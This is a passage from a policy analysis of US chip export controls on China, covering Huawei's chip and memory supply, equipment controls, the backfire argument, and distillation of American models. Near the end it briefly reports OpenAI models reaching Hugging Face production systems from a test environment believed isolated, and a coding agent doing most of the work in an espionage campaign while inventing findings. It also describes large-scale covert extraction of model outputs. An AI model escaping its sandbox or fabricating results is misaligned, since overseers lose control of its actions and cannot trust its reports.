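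The smaller die would therefore roughly double the usable share of each wafer. This gain probably explains why the 950 has a lower rated speed than the chip it replaces. Huawei could use larger dies in 2025 because many of them came from TSMC, which had made between two and three million for Huawei before 2025 and sold them to a shell company, in breach of the controls.

SMIC's capacity does not seem to be the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates it at at least 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 for processes of 7 nanometres or better, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to get millions of dies.

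### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output for the year depends heavily on where the memory comes from:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of an ordinary type, which Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
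| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative, but only about one Huawei chip in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chips with slower memory suit the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's question, but they lose more speed when the model writes its answer. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its compute output would still be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

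The main Chinese memory supplier is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). In late October 2026 it was about to start limited production of HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's H200. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). In tests the memory performed more like the previous generation. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* puts CXMT three to five years behind the leading producers.

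Memory should become less of a constraint as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times as its chips improve. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total compute of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

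In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. If China's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the country would need to add the equivalent of about 117 million that year, of which Huawei would supply 10–15%. Demand may well grow more slowly, but on these figures an adequate supply by 2030 looks unlikely.

### Running models and training them

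Chinese chips have done well at inference but struggled with training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results continually for weeks, so a fault or a slow connection in one place can hold up the rest. Huawei's software for managing this is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, Epoch AI reports.

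Chinese laboratories have since made some progress. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on Chinese chips by June 2026. That month, the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). This does not show that DeepSeek could have pretrained the model on Huawei chips.

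A stronger example is Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters that the state-owned company China Telecom trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* describes how the company's researchers redesigned the model to suit the chips. DeepSeek's researchers have found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. On that basis, the cluster was equivalent to about 4,900 H100s and would need about seven months for the training run in the first section's example.

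The next test is DeepSeek's V5, which the company reportedly plans to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, a version of the 950 with faster memory, in Inner Mongolia, according to the business site Inc. Russia. That would equal about 81,000 H100s and take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Business Standard's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that the two companies released programming tools for Ascend chips in September, and that Huawei expects developers to use its systems widely for training in 2027. Some of the tools work only on the newest chips, which few developers have, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*.

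### Why controls on equipment last longer

Blocking the sale of a chipmaking machine sets a country back more than blocking the sale of a chip, because the country loses every chip the machine would have made rather than a few years of one chip's work. The machines are also much harder to smuggle. An EUV machine weighs 165 tons and costs over $100 million, and its maker, ASML, knows who has bought each one.

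AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC, if the Dutch government had allowed the EUV sale in 2019. This claim can't be tested, but it shows how controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment depend on each other. If SMIC could have supplied Chinese developers, a ban on selling them Nvidia chips would have set them back much less.

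Learning to build an EUV machine takes many years. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, one of the machine's main components. It claimed an output of more than 15 watts and expects to need three to five years to bring the source to market. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that ASML's demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007. ASML did not introduce 250-watt sources for commercial production until 2018 and 2019. Langdao also seems to have measured its light before the losses from collecting it, which would inflate its figure relative to ASML's.

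The comparison suggests a gap of more than ten years, although a follower who knows that a design works can usually move faster than the pioneer did. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggests that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless.

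### Where the equipment controls leak

The largest gap is older lithography. SMIC makes its advanced chips on DUV machines, including types that foreign companies sold for less demanding work. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has also begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. If these machines work reliably in factories, they will weaken the controls on that generation of equipment. Ahn notes that China announced a DUV machine some years ago, but that he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

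China can still get parts and servicing for the machines it already owns, which is a second gap in the controls. Banning both would reduce existing production as well as future growth, but the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to join the ban. According to AI Frontiers, the rules in 2025 still allowed certain foreign tools and materials to reach factories that make Huawei's AI chips. Suppliers also have to know which factories those are. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei is building its own factories, and the controls do not cover all of them.

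The controls also have gaps because they vary by country and by tool. According to Epoch AI, the machines that etch the vertical connections in stacked chips are controlled if they come from the American company Lam Research but not if they come from Tokyo Electron. The machines that bond one die on top of another are not controlled at all. Huawei plans to use them for a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without printing finer features. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

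This route around the controls is slow. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell stacked chips in 2028, with much denser circuits in each layer. The United States also controls most of the tools that Huawei would need to improve yields and stack more than two layers.

### The backfire argument

Critics of the controls argue that they hasten the day when China no longer needs American chips. The argument has four premises:

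1. The controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have.
2. Sales to those customers pay for research and teach the chipmakers what to improve.
3. China therefore reaches an adequate supply sooner than it would have with open trade.
4. Earlier independence costs the United States more than it gains from the delay before then.

*US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes the first three arguments. Nvidia has made similar ones, and so has ASML's finance chief. He says a proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would push China to build its own chip tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. Both companies would sell more if Washington accepted these arguments, and Beijing would like the controls lifted.

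Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects revenue of about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Jensen Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero.

Export controls are only one cause of China's push to make its own chips. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to replace foreign core components with domestic ones. Both came years before the general restrictions on AI chips. In 2025, Beijing also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip over security concerns, and Nvidia reported a quarter without any H20 sales, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

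McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If so, China should have bought H200s eagerly once Washington approved them in December 2025. A year later, few seem to have arrived, though American conditions and delays may explain part of that. It seems at least as likely that Beijing wanted to reserve customers for Chinese suppliers. In that case, Huawei would have had some of its guaranteed demand even without the controls, although the controls may have made Beijing more determined.

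Research on American suppliers offers some support for the first premise. In 2024, Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors compared American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not target. Chinese competitors therefore had a wider opening than the rules required. But the loss of an American supplier does not prove that a Chinese one replaced it, let alone that it learned to make an equally good product.

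China's chip industry has more money to spend. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. SMIC spent $258 million on research and development that quarter, about 8% of its revenue. CXMT raised $8.6 billion when it listed its shares in July.

The strongest support for the argument that controls speed up Chinese chip development comes from software. Improving software depends more on demanding users than on advanced machines, and the shortage of Nvidia chips has pushed such users to Huawei. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese laboratories find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more laboratories. It thinks the loop is still in its early stages. A related argument, published in the Chinese technology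 policy newsletter Geopolitechs, is that developers who have moved to Chinese platforms would stay there. If so, lifting the controls later would not restore China's dependence on Nvidia.

The second premise is weaker for hardware, because Huawei already sells every chip it can make. While memory is short, more customers cannot raise its output and mostly raise its prices instead. Huawei and three other Chinese companies raised prices by 20–50% in 2026, as memory costs rose and production lagged behind demand. By the same reasoning, letting Nvidia sell more chips to China now would take few customers from Huawei, but it would begin to hurt Huawei if Chinese production caught up with demand.

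The third premise compares China's progress with what would have happened under open trade, and the controls on equipment are strong evidence against it. Under open trade, SMIC would probably have had EUV machines for several years. American policy has given Chinese chipmakers more customers but withheld the tools they need to supply those customers. So far, withholding the tools has probably had the larger effect.

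The argument that controls backfire is more convincing for Chinese toolmakers. A factory that can buy ASML's best machine has little reason to put up with a local company's first attempt, but export controls can leave it no choice. Good Chinese tools would eventually end the shortage of Chinese chips, so the controls seem most likely to speed up China's independence by creating demand for those tools.

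### When a delay now costs more delay later

The fourth premise is easy to misunderstand because dependence alone would not delay China's developers. If the United States sold China all the chips it wanted, China's dependence would matter only because Washington could cut off the supply later. The comparison is therefore between restricting chips now and keeping the option to restrict them later.

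Suppose controls starting in 2027 delay Chinese developers by six months, but also speed up China's chip industry so that the country becomes independent at the start of 2032. Suppose instead that the United States sells freely until 2032 and then stops. China would have built up less of its own industry by then, so it would stay dependent until 2036, and the cut-off would delay its developers by 12 months.

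| Period | Restrict now | Sell now, cut off in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 6 months' delay | None |
| 2032–2035 | None | 12 months' delay |
| From 2036 | None | None |

If a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear in any of the nine years from 2027 to 2035, the expected delay when it appears is (5 × 6) ÷ 9 = 3.3 months on the first path and (4 × 12) ÷ 9 = 5.3 months on the second. The backfire argument is right in this case, and the United States should wait.

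The result assumes that a future government will cut off the supply, despite the exporters' lost revenue and the risk of a crisis with China. If the chance of a cut-off is below 30 ÷ 48, or about 63%, restricting now gives the longer expected delay. The result also depends on when the dangerous capability is likely to appear. If it is twice as likely to appear in each of the first five years as in each of the last four, restricting now is better even if the later cut-off is certain.

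The last assumption is that the controls bring independence forward by four years. If they brought it forward by only one year, to 2035, the first path would provide eight years of six-month delays and tie with the second, even if the cut-off were certain to happen. The example also overstates the benefit of the second path by assuming the cut-off takes full effect at once. In practice, chips China had already bought or stockpiled would soften the effect.

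The United States could also sell chips freely while still withholding the machines that make them. China would then probably depend on imported chips for longer than on either of the other paths, but the United States would give up the current delay to China's AI and have to trust a later government to stop the sales.

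## Catching up by training on a rival's model outputs

A developer short of chips can avoid some of the work of building a strong model by training on the outputs of another developer's model. American AI companies accuse several Chinese laboratories of doing this covertly and on a huge scale. If this works well enough, it undermines the third premise of the case for delay, that no other channel makes up for the compute a rival loses.

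### How one model learns from another

In its original form, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015, distillation trained a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to each possible answer. Customers of a commercial model usually see only its text, so developers now tend to work like this:

1. The developer writes many prompts in an area it wants to improve, such as repairing faulty code.
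2. The teacher answers them, ideally with the reasoning that led to each answer.
3. The developer discards the bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. The student trains on what is left and becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. This is supervised fine-tuning.
5. The student practises on new problems and receives a reward for each one it solves. This is reinforcement learning.

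The teacher can also help with the last step. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a strong model can grade the student's attempts at long tasks whose results a simple test can't verify, such as converting a whole program into another programming language.

Imitating a teacher model makes reinforcement learning more productive because a student model learns little from problems it never solves. Suppose the student attempts each problem 16 times. If its success rate is one in 1,000, its chance of solving a given problem at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. If imitation raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

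### Which skills carry over

Mathematical reasoning transfers well to a model trained on a stronger model's outputs. In the January 2025 paper that introduced its R1 model, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without examples from R1, solved only 47%.

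Skill at narrow tasks also seems to transfer well. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a Chinese military team that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code. The team found no significant difference between the summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

Broad knowledge is harder to copy. For the 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly learned its style, and they improved little on tasks that the training data did not cover well. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding training examples. The experiment is old and used no long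 reasoning transcripts, so it probably understates what copying can do now, but the quality of the base model still matters.

Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that copying a model's outputs does not transfer its architecture or the engineering that makes it cheap to run, which a developer also needs. Safeguards do not reliably transfer either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distilled models helped with dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

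### Licensed use, synthetic data and covert extraction

Distillation is a standard technique and is not in itself illegal. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do the same with its models. Researchers also routinely train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early academic models, were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models.

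A customer's contract mostly determines how it may use a commercial model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. The disputed cases range from a university team that collects a few thousand answers to a company that uses thousands of fake accounts to collect millions. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* cites a 2024 project of the first kind at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.

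CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. The term therefore would not cover an American start-up that did the same thing to an American competitor. The definition suits a paper on national security, but it does not make clear whether the objection is to the copying, the fraud or the nationality of the copier.

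### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)). It said it had attributed each campaign to a specific laboratory with high confidence. By September it had reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, some of them much larger than the first three.

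| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |

Other American developers have made similar claims. In February OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not name the culprit.

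All three companies sell the models they say others are copying, and Anthropic has long campaigned for tighter chip controls. Outsiders can't check most of the claims, because nobody has independently published the account records or training data, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

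The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS cites this estimate but overstates the comparison when it concludes that each laboratory's share would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. An equal third of the tokens would be 8 to 21 times that figure, and the shares were far from equal. DeepSeek made under 1% of the exchanges, so if its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than it used to fine-tune R1.

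Alibaba's alleged campaign was larger, at 151 million exchanges. At the same number of tokens per exchange, these would contain 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, or a tenth to a quarter of the data for the whole training run in the first section's example. However, the average exchange may have been shorter, and much of the text may have been useless.

### Washington's response

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The office promised to share information with companies and help develop good defensive practices, and said the administration would explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. It also recognised that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the AI industry.

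A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter large-scale extraction by "entities of concern". *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests putting the laboratories on the Entity List and considering sanctions for trade secret theft, both under existing law. It acknowledges that treating a model's outputs as a trade secret would be a new interpretation of the law.

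Adding a company like DeepSeek to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get chips. But a listing may not stop American companies from serving it, CNAS explains, because BIS does not treat answering a query over the internet as exporting a controlled item. Zhipu, which is called Z.ai outside China, has been on the list since January 2025, yet Anthropic accuses it of running an extraction campaign in June 2026. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers to prohibit Americans from providing AI services to designated companies.

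The US government has been slow to impose penalties. In June the administration dropped a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation. On 8 September American agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

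### The other side

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, including the three that Anthropic named in February. He thinks they distil mainly because they lack good data. China has few companies like the American ones that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade training examples, and one team told him the Chinese suppliers it had tried were poor. He argues that independent laboratories are the most desperate for data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business.

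Anthropic's later claims about Alibaba weaken the second half of that argument. When Xu wrote, Anthropic had not publicly accused any big-company laboratory, and he took this as a sign that they depended less on distillation. The largest alleged campaign is now Alibaba's. If the accusation is true, Alibaba evidently found Claude's answers useful despite having its own data, though it may still need distillation less than Moonshot does.

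Fudan University's memo accuses the United States of applying a double standard. It notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and that the American maker of the coding tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without initially disclosing it. The second comparison is loose, because Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use. The memo's stronger argument is that Chinese developers have made real advances of their own, such as DeepSeek's techniques for reducing the memory and computation that long texts require.

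But the memo concedes that American measures could raise the cost of late-stage training in the short term and leave a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data. The admission carries some weight because it comes from Fudan, a Chinese public university arguing that distillation matters less than Washington believes.

### How much of the catch-up is copying?

Nobody has shown how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. In November 2026 an American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Cheung, a strong critic of the practice, calls its role important but "not decisive".

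A direct test of how much copying helps would require training a Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the base model nor the data, and that the test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing benchmark scores does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could equally be because programming skills are easier to copy or because Chinese companies concentrated on skills they could sell.

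CNAS argues instead from the companies' behaviour that distillation is worthwhile, since it would otherwise be "a remarkable strategic error" for such capable firms to invest so much in it. They probably do gain something, but even a small gain could justify the investment, because collecting outputs is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, saving at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, some of the apparent copying was also a way to serve customers without using Moonshot's own chips.

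Responses from Chinese models sometimes identify the model as Claude or as made by OpenAI. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences documented this in several models, including Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the internet now contains a lot of text from American models that any developer may train on by accident.

### The shortest lag that copying allows

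A follower can't learn from a model before it can query it. Counting from the day the leader first has the model, the lag is therefore at least

months until release + months to collect outputs + months to train and test the copy.

The collection stage can be very short. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. It also reports that Alibaba's collection peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a laboratory could collect as many exchanges in less than a week as the three laboratories in the February disclosure collected in total.

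Training on the outputs is also fairly quick. The 400-billion-weight model in the first section's example, trained once on 400 billion collected tokens, would need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 9.6 × 10²³ operations.

That is under 3% of the original training run, and 16,000 H100s could do it in less than two days. Data cleaning, reinforcement learning and testing would probably take longer.

IBTimes UK relays an unconfirmed claim by The Information that DeepSeek relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train a model called V4.1-Flash 1017. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. If the claim is true and "1017" stands for 17 October, DeepSeek took about six weeks in total to copy some of Astra's skills into an existing model, though not to match Astra.

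### Does copying make chip controls pointless?

Just Security argues that distillation undercuts chip controls, and a critic could go further and call them useless. Anthropic concludes instead that chip controls and limits on model access strengthen each other. A simple case shows that both can be right.

Suppose a follower can either develop a capability alone or copy it by training on a rival's model outputs, and takes the faster route. Under the lag formula, with methods improving threefold a year, developing it alone takes 10 months if the compute gap is 5.3-fold and 14 months if it is 11-fold. Copying takes five months, including a two-month wait for the rival to release its model.

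| Compute gap | Lag if copying is possible | Lag if copying is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 11 | 5 months | 14 months |

In this case, tighter chip controls add four months to the follower's delay if distillation is blocked and nothing if it isn't. Blocking distillation also adds more delay when chip controls are tight, because the follower's alternative is slower.

The example exaggerates by treating copying as a complete substitute for compute. The follower still needs a base model that can learn from the teacher's outputs, and pre-training that model takes nearly all the computation. It also needs chips for reinforcement learning and for serving its users. Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that copying has a smaller effect than in the example. Each doubling of the compute gap adds 2.3 months to the lag at MIRI's median rate, which includes copied models,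 and 3.1 months at Ho and colleagues' rate, which leaves out known copies. On those figures, copying would shorten the delay from chip controls by about a quarter, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

Anthropic also claims that a shortage of chips limits the amount of distillation itself. This is less convincing for the imitation step, because even 760 H100s, roughly the limit in the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad, could do the fine-tuning in the example above in about 37 days. The claim makes more sense for the reinforcement learning that follows, which can use much more compute.

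Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its controls. By the lag formula, that compute advantage gives a lead of only 11 to 14 months if methods improve three- to sixfold a year. A 24-month lead would require a far larger compute advantage or another advantage, such as better-kept secrets. Anthropic expects AI systems to speed up the leader's research, which could extend the lead, but this effect is harder to predict.

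### Keeping new models from the public

The obvious way to delay copying is to delay the model's release. If a rival needs three months to collect the model's outputs and train on them, but 10 months to build a comparable model independently, each month of waiting adds a month to the rival's lag for the first seven months. After that, the rival would finish its own model before it could finish a copy, so further waiting doesn't increase the lag.

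Even those seven months are less useful than they look. However long the developer holds a model back, the copy still arrives three months after ordinary American customers get the original. Delaying release therefore preserves the developer's internal lead but gives the rest of the American economy no extra time with a better model than its Chinese competitors have.

A developer can get more out of the waiting period by giving the model to selected customers first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in September it said it had seen no attempts to distil that model or Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the general public. This is encouraging, but laboratories had less reason to attack restricted models while they could query strong public ones. They would have more reason if every developer restricted its best model.

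The commercial cost of delaying releases depends on what competitors do. A company that holds back each model for four months, when new ones appear every four months, is always selling the previous generation. Its customers and the copiers can both move to another American developer. IBTimes UK's sources say that Chinese laboratories turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences, which suggests that the most permissive leading developer largely determines when copying can begin. There is no public estimate of the revenue that a general delay would cost. Uren notes that the June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because it effectively kept everyone from using them.

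A cheaper option is to sell the answers and hide the reasoning, which is the more valuable training data. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by 90–99%. The company says the safeguards wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards have also meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports.

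These are the company's own figures, and a large percentage cut can still leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly the total that caused alarm in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times what Anthropic then attributed to DeepSeek. The exchanges would be less useful without the hidden reasoning, but the Shanghai project used only about 5,000 answers.

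Xu doubts that any of these measures would hold China back for long. He thinks cutting off distillation would create demand for a Chinese training-data industry, which is far easier to build than a lithography machine. He has suggested that tolerating some distillation might help keep a competitor behind, because a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, though he expects able developers to overtake the teacher eventually. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on more advanced ones. If they are right, blocking distillation, like restricting chips, would delay Chinese developers somewhat now but risk making them more independent later. That independence could come sooner than it would with chip restrictions, since hiring people to write training data takes much less time than building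 a chip industry.

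## Theft, open release, shared know-how and controls on models

A developer that trains on a rival's outputs still has to build an imitation of the rival's model. Theft and open release give it the finished model, while papers and experienced staff help it build its own. A chip shortage limits what it can do next, but much more in some cases than in others.

### Stolen weights

The weights of a frontier model are a file that would fit on a few ordinary disks. At two bytes per weight, the 400-billion-weight model in the first section's example is 800 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under two hours. Training the model occupied 16,000 H100s for about 65 days. A thief gets the model without paying for that training, the data or the failed experiments.

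Chips then determine how many copies the thief can run. A chip shortage seriously handicaps a national economy, but it hardly matters to an intelligence agency that wants only a few copies to look for software flaws.

Chips also affect how soon the thief can develop a model better than the one it stole. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January, and a rival whose own work runs ten months behind steals it in March. The rival gets the capability eight months early. If it only runs the stolen model, the benefit ends in November, when its own programme reaches the same level, and it is ten months behind again. To stay closer, it has to steal the next model too or use the first one to speed up its own development.

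A capable thief would probably do the latter. It could question the stolen model without limits, read the reasoning that the developer hides from customers, and train the model further. The fine-tuning example in the last section needed only 760 H100s for about 37 days, so a chip shortage would do little to prevent modest improvements. Training a new generation takes much more compute. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, next year's equivalent of the 65-day run would take 325 days on the same 16,000 chips.

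In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose three ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states: protecting model weights, tracking chips and building safeguards into AI services. They consider it easy to patch known flaws in a developer's computers, but harder to guard against insiders and stop employees leaking for ideological reasons without slowing research. The actors they worry about might need only a few copies of a model to do great harm, so limiting the number of chips would be a poor substitute for protecting the weights.

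AI is also making skilled labour less of a constraint on the number of attempted break-ins. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, and the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's findings because it sometimes invented them. In July 2026, OpenAI models reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, from a test environment that OpenAI had believed was isolated. Attackers could use similar methods to steal model weights.

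### Open release and the hardware it needs

An open release gives everyone the weights at once, including people whom no chip rule targets. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Developers often compress weights to four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size the model takes up

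2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 18 of them. The model also needs memory for each user's text, and servers usually hold eight chips, so a realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost $600,000, or $1.2 million from a smuggler who charged double.

This puts the model out of reach of a hobbyist with a home computer. It also slows anyone who wants to serve millions of people, because every group of users needs another set of chips. But it does not stop a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group. C4ADS found Chinese universities and institutes buying 56 restricted chips in about six months, enough for two copies at 24 chips each. A foreign data centre could rent Chinese customers about 760 H100s, enough for 31 copies, without crossing the limit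 in the November 2026 rule.

Most users do not need to buy chips. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 24 of them cost $72 an hour, and customers from countries that are not under embargo can rent them legally. Other companies host Chinese models and sell access to them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's.

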